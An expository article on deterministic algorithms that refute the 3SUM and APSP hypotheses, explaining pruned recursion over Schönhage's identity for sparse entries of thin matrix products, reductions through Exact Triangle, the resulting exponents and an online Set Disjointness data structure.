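An algorithm that has to return exact integers cannot let t tend to zero. The usual remedy is a theorem Dario Bini proved in 1980. The algorithm treats t as a formal symbol, calculates with polynomials in t, and reads off the coefficient of the right power at the end. In a recursion, this adds only a little to the running time. In a typical case, *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) takes a tensor due to Coppersmith and Winograd whose border rank is at most q + 2, where q is a free parameter, raises it to a high power, and uses Bini's theorem to bound the exact rank.

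Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead set t to 1. This gives the ten products in the table with all their errors, but by the argument about addresses, the errors never reach an output that matters. A run then produces only the products with m inner levels, while the version with t produces all 2^L. This doesn't hurt the algorithm, because the tiles need products of equal shape anyway.

The main benefit is that every step uses only ordinary integers, and each output is a plain sum of leaves, without signs or powers of t. A reader can check the whole argument with school algebra. But the change is mostly in language, since the write-up still records the identity as a polynomial in three sets of variables and notes in a footnote that such polynomials are often called tensors.

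Rank can be a poor guide to total running time because it ignores additions. Coppersmith proved that multiplying an N by N^0.172 matrix by an N^0.172 by N matrix takes O(N² log² N) multiplications. *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates* (2014) uses a similar bound on all operations, including additions. It proves this bound separately in an appendix, because the bound does not follow from the number of multiplications alone and depends on particular features of Coppersmith's construction.

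### What tensors still offer an expert

Tensors make arguments about whole matrix products much shorter. Nesting one method inside another corresponds to multiplying their tensors, which also multiplies the matrix dimensions. *Fast matrix multiplication using coherent configurations* (2012) explains that finding the exponent ω for square matrices reduces to bounding the rank of matrix multiplication tensors. An inequality of Schönhage's extends this to several independent products, and it holds for border rank too. For the ten products it becomes 9^(ω/3) + 4^(ω/3) ≤ 10, which gives ω below 2.594 without a recursion tree. This bound is far from the true value of 9/4, but it was a large improvement on Strassen's 2.81.

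Tensors are also well suited to proving that a method is the best possible. Winograd, and independently Hopcroft and Kerr, proved in 1971 that the 2 by 2 matrix product has rank seven, so no scheme can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's seven. Landsberg later proved that its border rank is also seven over the complex numbers, which rules out six even for approximate schemes. *Inner Rank and Lower Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) gave a short proof that the border rank is seven over every field.

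A better identity than Schönhage's ten products would help the new algorithm most. Alman and Vassilevska Williams left open whether other tensors could replace Schönhage's. Working with two of Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) found one that can, in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*. This tensor, also Schönhage's, is the one behind Coppersmith's N^0.172 algorithm. It computes a 2 by 2 outer product and an inner product of length two with five multiplications instead of six. It raises the limit on D from N^0.1204 to N^0.172. When N is at least D^18, it also raises the algorithm's speedup over N² from a factor of D^0.063 to D^0.092.

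In this tensor, unlike in the ten products, one variable belongs to both the inner and the outer product. The small matrix products from one run therefore overlap, and their inputs can no longer be independent. Majdoddin restores the independence by relabelling the inputs and combining the recursion with its mirror image, which swaps left and right. Each entry of XY is then a sum of 2m + 1 outputs from different runs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's condition of one output per entry is therefore convenient but not essential.

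Most other candidates fail. Computer searches have found fast schemes for 145 formats of small matrix products, but Majdoddin proves that none of these formats gives any saving when used this way. Five multiplications of this kind also require the shared variable. Without it, the inner product can have only one term, and the direct method would also need just five multiplications.

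## Computing only the entries that are wanted

Running the recursion on every tile computes all N² entries of XY, but 3SUM and APSP require only the entries at a sparse set W of positions. Let D be a power of four, let N be at least D^18, and let W contain at most N²/√D positions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams prove that a deterministic algorithm can then compute the entries of XY at all positions in W in O(N² log² D / D^(1/18)) steps, for any integer matrices X and Y whose entries are no larger than a fixed power of N.

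The matrices do not have to be sparse, and the positions in W can lie anywhere. Computing the N²/√D entries one by one would take N²√D multiplications, and computing the whole product would take N^(2+o(1)) steps. The new bound is lower than N² by a power of D, so for large inputs the algorithm takes fewer steps than the full product has entries. If D is N^(1/18), the largest value the theorem allows, the saving is a factor of about N^(1/324).

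The algorithm changes the recursion to prepare the inputs of each band of blocks only once and to follow only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Many branches could still remain. Any of the ten products can occur at each of the m inner levels, so a single entry depends on 10^m leaves. Since D = 4^m, this is about D^1.66 leaves, more than the D multiplications of the direct method. For D = 16, that is 100 leaves against 16 multiplications. The recursion can only save work if the wanted entries share most of their leaves.

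### Preparing the inputs once

A band's encoding is a list of 10^L numbers, one for each leaf, and takes O(10^L) steps to compute. All tiles in a band share its encoding, so with 1,000 bands of each kind, a million tiles need only 2,000 encodings.

Encoding each tile separately would be too slow. A tile has M = (L choose m)·9^(L−m) outputs, counting all the small products that one run can compute. M is a single term in the binomial expansion of (9 + 1)^L, so it is smaller than 10^L. Separate encodings would take more than one step per entry of XY before the first multiplication. Shared encodings take the same time whatever W is, and their time per tile falls as the number of bands grows, which is one reason N has to be large compared with D.

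### Skipping branches

Each call in the pruned recursion receives a list of the outputs it must compute. If an output's address begins with zᵢⱼ, only the product Pᵢⱼ contributes to it, and the algorithm passes the rest of the address to that product's branch. If the address begins with z₀, all ten products contribute, and the algorithm passes the rest to all ten branches. It removes duplicates from each branch's list and skips any branch whose list is empty. At a leaf it looks up the two encoded numbers and multiplies them, and on the way back up it assembles only the wanted outputs.

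For example, suppose L = 2, m = 1, and the wanted outputs are z₀z₁₁ and z₁₂z₀. The output z₀z₁₁ sends the remainder z₁₁ to all ten branches, and z₁₂z₀ sends the remainder z₀ to the branch P₁₂. Nine branches receive only z₁₁ and lead to one leaf each. The branch P₁₂ receives both remainders and leads to ten leaves, because the leaf for z₁₁ is also one of the ten for z₀. The algorithm visits 19 of the 100 leaves, whereas computing the two outputs separately would take 20 visits.

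Here the algorithm avoids only one leaf visit, but in larger cases thousands of outputs can depend on the same leaf, which the algorithm still visits only once. The running time therefore depends on the number of different leaves below the wanted outputs.

The running time also depends on the additions. In Strassen's algorithm these take little time because most of them happen near the bottom of the tree, but this argument fails once most of the tree is missing. Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead match each remainder on a call's list with a leaf below that call. The path to this leaf follows Pᵢⱼ wherever the remainder has zᵢⱼ and P₀ wherever it has z₀. Different remainders lead to different leaves, and the algorithm visits all of them, so at each of the L + 1 depths the lists contain at most as many remainders in total as there are visited leaves. Handling a remainder takes O(L) steps,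 for a total of O(L²) steps per visited leaf.

### Private and shared leaves

Leaves have addresses, as outputs do, and a leaf's address names one of the ten products for each of the L levels. In the example with L = 6 and m = 2, the output z₁₃ z₀ z₂₁ z₃₃ z₀ z₁₂ depends on the leaves with P₁₃, P₂₁, P₃₃ and P₁₂ at its four outer levels and any product at levels 2 and 5.

One of these 100 leaves, P₁₃ P₀ P₂₁ P₃₃ P₀ P₁₂, has P₀ at both inner levels. It is the output's private leaf, which means no other output the algorithm reads depends on it. Any other output with the same inner levels differs at some outer level, so it needs a different product there. An output with different inner levels has some zᵢⱼ at level 2 or 5, and P₀ does not contribute to any zᵢⱼ.

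The order of a leaf is m minus the number of P₀'s in its address. A private leaf has order 0. Replacing P₀ with one of the nine other products at d of the m inner levels gives a leaf of order d, so each output depends on

α_d = (m choose d)·9^d

leaves of order d. The whole tree contains

β_d = (L choose m−d)·9^(L−m+d)

leaves of order d, because m − d levels have P₀ and each of the others has one of nine products. For L = 6 and m = 2, the numbers are as follows.

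| Order d | Leaves per output (α_d) | Outputs per leaf | Leaves in the tree (β_d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 98,415 |
| 1 | 18 | 5 | 354,294 |
| 2 | 81 | 15 | 531,441 |

The remaining 15,850 of the million leaves have P₀ at three or more levels, and no output that the algorithm reads depends on them.

There are more leaves of higher order per output, but more outputs depend on each one. With these small parameters, this sharing does not save enough multiplications to match the direct method. If a quarter of the outputs are wanted (the fraction 1/√D for D = 16), the algorithm visits about 24,600 private leaves and possibly all the leaves of orders 1 and 2, which takes up to 910,000 multiplications. The direct method takes about 394,000.

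The difficulty is that β_d grows with the order. Each β_d is the previous one multiplied by 9(m − d + 1)/(L − m + d), which is 3.6 and then 1.5 in the example. With enough levels for the same m, β_d shrinks instead. Alman and Vassilevska Williams set L = 19m, which makes the factor at most 9m/(18m + 1). This is less than one half, so β_d is at most M/2^d. For m = 2 and L = 38, the numbers of leaves of orders 0, 1 and 2 are in the ratio 703 : 342 : 81.

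The halving matters because the high orders contain too many leaves per output to count output by output. The proof therefore counts every leaf of high order in the tree, whether or not a wanted output depends on it, and this gives a useful bound only if there are few such leaves in total. L = 10m is the best choice for computing the whole product, but it makes the factor close to 1 for small d. There are then about as many leaves of each low order as there are outputs, so counting them this way does not prove any saving.

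Without pruning, L = 19m would be a poor choice, because computing the whole product would take about N²·D^0.2 steps. One product in ten is P₀, so a typical leaf has P₀ at about 1.9m levels, but the algorithm reads no output that depends on a leaf with P₀ at more than m levels. The pruned recursion never reaches those leaves, and it would visit fewer than 2M leaves per tile even if every entry were wanted.

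### Counting the visited leaves

Let U be the set of wanted outputs in one tile. Each wanted output depends on α_d leaves of order d, so the algorithm visits at most |U|·α_d of them. It also visits at most β_d, because the tree contains at most β_d leaves of that order. The proof uses the bound |U|·α_d for orders up to m/9 and the bound β_d for higher orders.

The higher orders are easy. Since β_d is at most M/2^d, adding up all the orders above m/9 gives less than 2M/2^(m/9).

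For the lower orders, the proof must bound the sum of (m choose d)·9^d over all d up to m/9. For these d, 9^d = 72^d/8^d is at most 72^(m/9)/8^d. By the binomial theorem, the sum of (m choose d)/8^d over all d from 0 to m is (9/8)^m. Each wanted output therefore has at most 72^(m/9)·(9/8)^m leaves of low order. This is less than 208^(m/9), and so less than 256^(m/9), which equals 2^m/2^(m/9).

Together, the two parts show that the algorithm visits at most

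(2^m·|U| + 2M) / 2^(m/9)

leaves in the tile. Because D = 4^m, 2^m is √D and 2^(m/9) is D^(1/18). If one output in √D is wanted, then √D·|U| = M, and the bound is 3M/D^(1/18).

For example, when m = 9, D = 262,144, L = 171 and one output in 512 is wanted. Each wanted output has 1 + 81 = 82 leaves of orders 0 and 1, for a total of 0.16M. The whole tree has about 0.34M leaves of orders 2 to 9. The algorithm therefore performs at most about half a multiplication per output of the tile, although each wanted output depends on a billion leaves. The direct method performs 512 multiplications per output of the tile.

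The bound for a tile is linear in |U|, so the total over all tiles is the same whether the wanted entries are spread evenly or crowded into a few tiles. There are at most N²/√D wanted entries, and the tiles have at most 4N² outputs altogether, so the algorithm visits O(N²/D^(1/18)) leaves. It spends O(L²) steps on each, and L is proportional to log D, which gives the factor log² D in the theorem. The encodings and the bookkeeping fit within the same bound. All the numbers stay below a fixed power of N, so each fits in a constant number of machine words.

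The same calculation gives a running time of O((N² + |W|√D) log² D / D^(1/18)) for larger sets W. Up to logarithmic factors, this is less than N² as long as W contains fewer than N²/D^(4/9) entries.

None of this helps at practical sizes. Ignoring other constants, D^(1/18) exceeds L² only when m is at least 217, and N then has more than 2,300 digits.

### Where the exponents come from

The number 18 appears in both the saving and the condition on N, for unrelated reasons. In the saving, D^(1/18), it is 2 times 9. The number of leaves halves with each order, so counting all the leaves from order m/9 upwards gives a factor of 2^(m/9). Since D = 4^m, this factor equals D^(1/18).

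Splitting at a higher order would shrink the high-order part further, but would give each wanted output more leaves of low order. The proof can tolerate slightly more of these leaves, since 208 is less than 256. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams's table of parameters, the best split for L = 19m improves the saving only from D^0.0556 to D^0.0578. They chose m/9 to keep the arithmetic simple.

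Requiring N to be at least D^18 ensures that a tile fits into the product and that the encodings don't take too much computation. A tile has at most (19e·3^18)^m rows, where e is about 2.718, or about (2.0·10^10)^m. For the encodings, the proof requires N to be at least about (2.8·10^10)^m. D^18 equals 4^(18m), or about (6.9·10^10)^m, which is large enough for both, while D^17 is about (1.7·10^10)^m, which is too small for either. These estimates are loose, however, and a more careful calculation with the same L allows N to be as small as about D^16.

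Raising the ratio of L to m increases the saving, because the number of leaves falls faster from one order to the next. But it also makes the tiles and the encodings larger, so N has to be a higher power of D.

### Why this identity works

The count depends on the fact that, of Schönhage's ten products, only Pᵢⱼ contributes to the output zᵢⱼ. At 18 out of every 19 levels, a wanted output therefore leads into a single branch. The paths to its leaves divide only at the m inner levels.

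In Strassen's scheme, every entry of a 2 by 2 product uses at least two of the seven multiplications, so the recursion tree for a single entry branches at every level. For matrices with N = 2^L rows, some entries depend on 2^L = N leaves, the same number of multiplications as in the direct method, and others depend on as many as 4^L = N². Pruning the tree to compute a single entry therefore never takes fewer multiplications than the direct method.

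Before this project, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried without success to prune algorithms based on other identities, including ones that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. They do not analyse these failures in detail, but they attribute the success with Schönhage's identity to its sparsity and the way outputs share leaves. The simplest Coppersmith–Winograd identity lacks this sparsity. For any value of its parameter q, one output depends on all q + 2 products, and each of the other q outputs depends on two, so here too the paths divide at every level. This plausibly explains the failures but does not prove that such identities are useless.

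Karingula and Lovett show that paths may divide at every step if enough outputs share the branches. They start from a smaller version of Schönhage's identity, which has seven products instead of ten. They combine k levels of it into one step, and exactly one of the k levels is an inner level. Each output of a step is the sum of six shared products minus one private product. A step has k·6^(k−1) outputs but only 6^k shared products. For k = 81, the smallest value their proof allows, there are 13.5 outputs for each shared product.

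Each step halves the inner dimension of the matrices, so t steps are enough when the inner dimension is 2^t. A wanted entry generates one private request and six shared requests at every step. After t steps, it has generated (t choose s)·6^s requests that went through s shared steps. The number of available positions also limits these requests, and this limit falls as s grows. The proof takes the smaller of the two bounds for each s, so s has the same role as the order of a leaf. This argument is shorter, but it gives a smaller saving and needs far thinner matrices, with N at least the 486th power of the inner dimension instead of the 18th.

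According to Majdoddin, the original pruning requires one private product for the inner output and one product for each outer output. The five-product tensor that can replace the ten products also meets this requirement.

### Earlier pruning techniques

Most of the methods are older than the result. The encoding is an algorithm that Frank Yates published in 1937 and is standard in recursive matrix multiplication. Since 1971, engineers have pruned the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, by skipping intermediate steps that do not affect the frequencies they need. But every frequency depends on the whole signal, so this pruning can save at most a logarithmic factor.

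Alman and Vassilevska Williams also compare the pruned recursion with trimmed Möbius inversion, a 2010 method for computing sums over families of sets while skipping the sets that do not matter. A 2025 technique by Alman and Baitian Li, which evaluates circuits with a similar recursive structure on sparse inputs, is even closer. The pruned recursion reverses this technique, so that the outputs are sparse instead of the inputs. None of these earlier methods supplied the count of leaves, which shows that pruning this recursion saves a power of D.

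## From sparse triangles to 3SUM and APSP, without randomness

To apply the matrix algorithm to 3SUM and APSP, Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduce both problems to Exact Triangle, and Exact Triangle to questions about unweighted triangles. They write of this part of their paper that "almost nothing in this section is new". They reworked only the reduction from Exact Triangle, because no existing deterministic version produced matrices thin enough for the new algorithm.

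### Wanted entries as triangles

Take a graph with two large parts, A and B, of n vertices each, and a middle part of at most D vertices. Let X and Y record the edges to the middle part, as before, and let the wanted positions be the edges between A and B. Each wanted entry of XY is then the number of triangles through the corresponding edge.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this problem Lopsided All-Edges Sparse Triangle. Only the edges between A and B have to be sparse, while edges to the middle part can have any density. If there are at most n²/√D edges between A and B and n is at least D^18, the matrix algorithm takes about n²/D^(1/18) steps.

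Counting triangles is also at least as hard, up to logarithmic factors, as computing wanted entries of a product of integer matrices. If the matrix entries have b binary digits, we can split each matrix into b matrices of zeros and ones, one for each digit, and get the wanted entries by solving about b² triangle problems. For Exact Triangle, it is enough to know whether each edge lies in a triangle, without counting the triangles.

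### Replacing weights with labels

An input to Exact Triangle is a graph with three parts A, B and C of n vertices each, and an integer weight on every edge between two parts. Any other graph can be converted to this form by making three copies of its vertices and giving each missing edge a weight too large to be part of a zero triangle.

A zero triangle is defined by its three weights, but the lopsided problem has no weights. The reduction therefore replaces each weight with its remainder modulo a prime p between √D/2 and √D. If D is 64, for example, the range is 4 to 8 and the candidates are 5 and 7.

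Suppose that the edge ab has weight 7 and that C contains two vertices, c and c′. The edges bc and ac have weights −3 and −4, so abc is a zero triangle. The edges bc′ and ac′ have weights 3 and −5, so the triangle abc′ has total weight 5. Both totals are zero modulo 5. The triangle abc′ is a false positive for p = 5, meaning that p divides its total weight although the total is not zero.

The reduction next groups the pairs (a, b) by the remainder r of their weight. Within a group r is fixed, so p divides the total weight of a triangle exactly when

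w(a,c) + r ≡ −w(b,c) (mod p).

The left side depends only on a and c, and the right side only on b and c. The reduction can therefore make p copies of each vertex c, labelled 0 to p − 1, and use them as middle vertices. It joins a to the copy whose label equals the left side, and b to the copy whose label equals the right side. Then a and b have a common neighbour among the copies of c exactly when the two labels agree.

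In the example, the weight 7 leaves the remainder 2 modulo 5 and 0 modulo 7. The labels are as follows.

| Vertex | Total weight | Labels from a and b, p = 5 | Labels from a and b, p = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 7 − 3 − 4 = 0 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| c′ | 7 + 3 − 5 = 5 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4 |

The labels for the zero triangle agree for both primes, as they would for any prime. The labels for c′ agree only modulo 5.

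The instances also have to be the right size. Since p is less than √D, the reduction can put √D vertices of C into one middle part, with all their copies, without exceeding D. It cuts C into about n/√D pieces of this size. The n² pairs form p groups, and the reduction splits any group with more than n²/√D pairs. This gives at most 2√D sets of pairs, and combining each set with each piece of C takes at most 4n calls to the triangle algorithm. The reduction can write down all the instances before the first call.

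### Scanning for true zero triangles

When the triangle algorithm finds a common neighbour for a pair (a, b), the reduction goes through the vertices in that piece of C and adds up the original weights, stopping as soon as it finds a zero triangle. If c were missing from the example, the algorithm would still report a triangle for p = 5 because of c′, but the scan would find nothing. The reduction never gives a wrong answer. It misses no zero triangle, because every prime divides zero, and it reports one only after checking the original weights.

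False positives add to the running time. Every failed scan covers at least one of them, and different scans cover different ones, so there are at most as many failed scans as false positives. Even for a well-chosen prime, there can be about n³ log n/√D false positives. Each scan covers √D vertices, so the scans could take about n³ log n steps in total, which is no better than checking every triangle.

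Alman and Vassilevska Williams shorten the scans by using smaller pieces of C, with √D/g vertices each. The bound on the number of failed scans stays the same, and each scan takes 1/g of the time, but the reduction now needs up to 4ng calls. Since each call takes about n²/D^(1/18) steps, the calls take about n³g/D^(1/18) steps in total and the scans about n³/g, ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting g to D^(1/36) makes both totals about n³/D^(1/36), so the reduction saves a factor of D^(1/36), compared with D^(1/18) for the matrix algorithm.

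All of this saving comes from the matrix algorithm. The same reduction takes n³ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, if it uses the straightforward method for finding triangles instead.

### Finding a good prime

No single prime works well for every input. For example, if all the weights are multiples of 5, then 5 divides the total weight of every triangle, so every triangle with nonzero total weight is a false positive for p = 5. A random prime avoids this problem on average, but a deterministic algorithm has to find a good prime for the input it receives.

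An averaging argument shows that a suitable prime exists. For example, let D be 10,000 and let every total lie between −3,000,000 and 3,000,000. The candidates are the ten primes between 50 and 100. A nonzero total can be divisible by at most three of them, because even the product of the four smallest, 53 · 59 · 61 · 67, is more than 12 million. Each triangle is therefore a false positive for at most three of the ten primes, so for some prime, at most three tenths of the triangles are false positives.

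The proportion of false positives falls as the primes get larger. If the weights are at most n^ν and D is a fixed power of n, only a constant number of candidate primes can divide any one nonzero total, and there are on the order of √D/log D candidates. The average number of false positives per prime is therefore at most on the order of n³ log n/√D, and the best prime has no more than the average.

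To find this prime, the reduction counts, for each candidate p, the triangles whose total weight is divisible by p. Every count includes the same true zero triangles, so the prime with the lowest count has the fewest false positives.

Checking all n³ triangles would take too long, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams use matrix multiplication to count the ones that pass the test. They represent a weight with remainder s by x^s, since multiplying powers adds their exponents. In the example with p = 5, the edges to c give x¹ · x² = x³, and those to c′ give x⁰ · x³ = x³, so the entry for the pair (a, b) is 2x³. The weight of the pair has remainder 2, so the other two weights must add up to 3 modulo 5. The coefficient of x³ is therefore the number of triangles that pass, which is 2. Modulo 7, the entry is 1 + x⁵ and the required remainder is 0, so only one triangle passes, and the reduction would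 choose 7.

One product of two n by n matrices of such polynomials gives the counts for all pairs. The reduction needs fewer than √D of these products, and each operation on polynomials takes at most about D steps. Even with Strassen's algorithm from 1969, choosing the prime takes O(n^2.9) steps when D is at most n^(1/18). The rest of the algorithm takes longer, so choosing the prime deterministically does not affect the exponent.

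### Where the pieces came from

Earlier reductions used random hashing to turn numbers into small labels. The reductions from 3SUM by Pătraşcu and by Kopelowitz, Pettie and Porat used random functions that nearly preserve sums. In 2020, Vassilevska Williams and Xu gave a reduction from Exact Triangle whose parameters suit the lopsided problem. They multiplied all the weights by a random number modulo a large prime. Then, for each edge, they added a random value for one endpoint and subtracted a random value for the other. These extra values cancel around a triangle, so zero triangles remain zero. They also spread the false positives evenly over the edges, which the method required. The scans in the new reduction depend only on the total number of false positives, so choosing a good prime is enough.

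Chan and Xu later gave a deterministic reduction from Exact Triangle, but for graphs with three parts of similar size. Grouping pairs by weight doesn't work there because exact integer weights take too many different values. Instead, they grouped each pair (a, b) by a reference vertex k for which the total weight of a, b and k was already known, and found these vertices by working through the binary digits of the weights. This produces no false positives, but it needs too many labels when the middle part is small.

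Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept Chan and Xu's way of building the instances and searching for the triangle, but applied it to remainders instead of exact weights. The method of choosing a prime by counting false positives comes from Fischer, Kaliciak and Polak, who used it for 3SUM and counted with the fast Fourier transform. The triangle algorithm could also do the counting, but only if it returned numbers of triangles. The reduction counts with matrix multiplication instead, so it works with any algorithm that can tell whether each edge lies in a triangle.

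The new reduction is a fairly small modification of known ones. Chan, Itakura and colleagues write that the consequences for 3SUM and APSP follow "more or less immediately" once the matrix problem is solved. They note that deterministic reductions already existed for integers. For real inputs, the known reductions were still randomized when the write-up appeared.

### What determinism adds

A randomized algorithm would also have refuted both hypotheses. With a random prime, the reduction from Exact Triangle would still always give the right answer, because it checks the original weights, and only its running time would depend on chance. Making the algorithm deterministic replaces an expected running time with a guaranteed one. It also refutes the hypotheses even if they are restricted to deterministic algorithms.

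Derandomizing an algorithm can be a substantial problem in itself. Williams's 2014 algorithm for APSP was randomized, and making it deterministic took a further paper, by Chan and Williams.

For 3SUM, the direct reduction by Kopelowitz, Pettie and Porat preserves the whole saving but is randomized. Fischer, Kaliciak and Polak had made it deterministic, but Majdoddin calculates that their proof preserves only about one twenty-fifth of the saving. The route through Exact Triangle preserves a quarter, so it was the better deterministic option. Karingula and Lovett, who did not try to optimize their exponents, use Fischer, Kaliciak and Polak's direct reduction for 3SUM and the write-up's reduction from Exact Triangle for APSP.

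### From 3SUM to Exact Triangle

The reduction from 3SUM first arranges the numbers in a list so that the only solutions left to find have the form xᵢ + xⱼ = xᵢ₊ⱼ, a problem called Convolution-3SUM. Pătraşcu placed each number at a position given by a hash of its value, such as its remainder after division by about n. Remainders add when numbers do, apart from wrapping around, so the position of a sum is the sum of the positions. Several numbers may land on the same position, which requires some extra work. Chan and He later showed how to choose the hash function without randomness.

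The second step turns positions into triangles. Suppose the list has 100 entries, and consider i = 27 and j = 45, so that i + j = 72. The reduction builds one graph for each possible tens digit of i, which here is 2. In this graph, one vertex stands for the tens digit of j, which is 4, a second for the units digit of j, which is 5, and a third for the sum of the two units digits, which is 12. Any two of these vertices determine one of the three positions:

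- The digits 4 and 5 give j = 45, so the edge between them has weight x₄₅.
- The units digit 5 and the sum 12 give i = 20 + 12 − 5 = 27, so this edge has weight x₂₇.
- The tens digit 4 and the sum 12 give i + j = 20 + 40 + 12 = 72, so this edge has weight −x₇₂.

The triangle has total weight zero exactly when x₂₇ + x₄₅ = x₇₂. There are ten graphs, one for each tens digit, and each has at most 19 vertices in a part. For a list of n numbers, the same construction gives about √n graphs with about √n vertices in each part.

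If Exact Triangle on N vertices takes N^(3−δ) steps, each of these graphs, with about √n vertices, takes about n^(3/2−δ/2) steps, and all √n of them take about n^(2−δ/2). The exponent for 3SUM therefore improves half as much as the exponent for Exact Triangle.

### From APSP to Exact Triangle

APSP is equivalent to computing the (min,+)-product of two matrices A and B, whose (i,j) entry is the smallest value of A[i,k] + B[k,j] over all k. Vassilevska Williams and Williams showed in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that APSP has a truly subcubic algorithm exactly when there is one for deciding whether a weighted graph contains a triangle of negative total weight.

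Binary search can find entry (i, j) of the product in about log n rounds. Each round tests whether A[i,k] + B[k,j] < t for some k, where t is the current guess. This holds exactly when an edge of weight −t between i and j lies in a negative triangle whose other two edges have weights A[i,k] and B[k,j]. Each round can test all n² entries at once.

Each round needs an answer for every pair (i, j), but a triangle-detection algorithm gives only one answer for the whole graph. The reduction divides each of the three parts into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) vertices, which makes n² combinations of three groups, and runs the detection algorithm on each combination. Whenever there is a negative triangle, it finds one, records the pair (i, j), deletes the edge between them and runs the algorithm again. Every run either finishes a combination or deletes one of the n² edges, so about 2n² runs on small graphs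 are enough.

The remaining step is to detect negative triangles with an algorithm for zero triangles. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu note that the reduction for integers does this bit by bit. One number is smaller than another if their binary digits agree up to some point and the smaller number then has a 0 where the larger has a 1. For example, 9 is smaller than 12 because their binary forms, 1001 and 1100, agree in the first digit and have a 0 and a 1 in the second. A comparison therefore becomes about log n tests for equality. With some care about carrying digits, each test becomes an Exact Triangle problem.

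If Exact Triangle takes n^(3−δ) steps, each small graph takes n^(1−δ/3) steps, so the whole computation takes n^(3−δ/3) steps up to logarithmic factors. The reduction therefore keeps only a third of the improvement in the exponent. Sheffield, Vassilevska Williams and Xi showed that a reduction of this kind cannot do better if it has to work for every condition on the three edge weights. A better reduction has to use either something specific to the problem or an algorithm that gives an answer for every edge instead of one for the whole graph.

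### The exponents

With D at its largest permitted size of n^(1/18), the simpler matrix algorithm saves a factor of n^(1/324) on each product, up to logarithms. Half of this saving in the exponent carries over to Exact Triangle, which gives an exponent of 3 − 1/648. The reduction in the exponent for 3SUM is half that for Exact Triangle, which gives 2 − 1/1296, and the reduction for APSP is a third of that for Exact Triangle, which gives 3 − 1/1944. The published bounds use the data structure version of the algorithm, which saves a factor of D^0.063, or n^0.0035, on each product. The table also lists the exponents that Majdoddin reached later in October 2026, again without randomness.

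| Problem | Share of the saving kept | Simpler algorithm | Data structure version | Majdoddin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Triangle | 1/2 | 2.99846 | 2.99825 | 2.9945 |
| 3SUM | 1/4 | 1.99923 | 1.99913 | 1.9945 |
| APSP | 1/6 | 2.99949 | 2.99942 | 2.9945 |

The simpler algorithm is already fast enough for the rounded exponent of 2.9995 in the write-up's abstract, but not quite for the 1.9992.

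Part of Majdoddin's improvement comes from the five-product tensor, which lowers the 3SUM exponent to 1.99863 with the original reductions. The rest comes from new reductions that keep the whole saving for all three problems, apart from a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. They use about log n rounds, each with a modulus built from several primes, instead of a single prime. They choose these primes one at a time to leave as few false positives as possible among the candidates that survived the earlier rounds. The triangle algorithm supplies the counts for these choices, so it has to count triangles, not just detect them, and each call depends on the results of earlier ones.

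### How large the input has to be

The savings are far too small to matter in practice. Ignoring constant factors, n^0.0008 reaches 2 only when n is about 10^376. For APSP, n^0.0005 reaches 2 near 10^602.

The construction does not apply to inputs of any realistic size. The reduction from Exact Triangle requires D to be at least 16, and the matrix algorithm requires n to be at least D^18. The smallest graph that meets both conditions has 2^72 vertices in each part, or about 4.7 × 10^21. The reduction from 3SUM produces graphs with only about √n vertices, so the 3SUM input would need about 10^43 numbers. For APSP, the small graphs have n^(1/3) vertices, so the original graph would need about 10^65 vertices.

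Better exponents do not necessarily make the method more practical. Majdoddin's new reductions multiply the running time by a large power of log n. With the original matrix algorithm, they become faster than the published 3SUM algorithm only when n has about 200,000 digits.

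## Answering queries that arrive one at a time

Alman and Vassilevska Williams added a data structure to the model's proof. The data structure computes single entries of XY on request, without needing a list of the wanted entries in advance.

### Online Set Disjointness

The data structure solves online Set Disjointness. An algorithm receives two lists of N sets, S₁ to S_N and T₁ to T_N, over a universe of D elements, and may take some time to prepare. Pairs of indices (I, J) then arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must decide whether S_I and T_J share an element before it sees the next pair. If row I of X marks the elements of S_I and column J of Y marks those of T_J, the (I, J) entry of XY is the number of elements the two sets share.

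In the offline version, the pairs arrive together with the sets. Karingula and Lovett use only this version, which is enough for 3SUM and APSP. An offline algorithm may depend on having all the pairs in advance. The pruned recursion, for instance, uses them to determine which leaves to skip. An online algorithm has to prepare for all N² possible requests. If it prepares in fewer than N² steps, it cannot store a separate number for every entry, so it has to use each stored number for many entries.

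Before the write-up, the problem had essentially two known solutions, both straightforward. The table compares them with the data structure, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Preparation | Each request |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the whole product first (D ≤ N^0.321) | N^(2+o(1)) | one lookup |
| Compute each entry on request | only storing the sets | D |
| Data structure (N ≥ D^18) | N²/D^0.063 | D^0.437 |

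If D is N^(1/18), the preparation takes about N^1.9965 steps. Each request then takes about N^0.024 steps, compared with N^0.056 for the direct method. Ignoring small factors, the data structure is faster than both other methods when there are between N²/D^1.063 and N²/D^0.437 requests. With fewer requests, the preparation takes longer than computing the entries directly, and with more, computing the whole product is faster.

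The data structure still takes nearly N² steps to prepare, which limits its uses. *Range Queries for Permutation Pattern Matching* (2026) studies a problem equivalent to online Set Disjointness but could not use the data structure to speed up its counting algorithm, partly because that algorithm has only about n^(7/4) steps available for preparation.

The data structure works only when the universe is small, so it does not disprove an earlier trade-off for sets of any kind. Kopelowitz, Pettie and Porat derived that trade-off from the 3SUM hypothesis, and *Quantum Fine-Grained Lower Bounds for SetDisjointness via Sub-Linear Reductions from 3SUM* (2026) restates it. Under this bound, if N is the total size of the sets, and an algorithm prepares in N^p steps and answers each request in N^q steps, then p + 2q must be at least 2. Because the hypothesis is false, the derivation no longer supports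 the bound.

### Boxes

As before, each entry of XY is the sum of the products at 10^m leaves, where D = 4^m. A leaf's order is the number of the entry's m inner levels at which the leaf does not have P₀. There are more leaves of high order, but many entries share each one.

The data structure therefore treats leaves of order below some threshold t differently from the rest. During the preparation, it adds up the leaves of order t or more in groups, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call boxes, and stores the totals. To answer a request, it reads the entry's leaves of order below t one by one and adds the stored totals of the entry's boxes.

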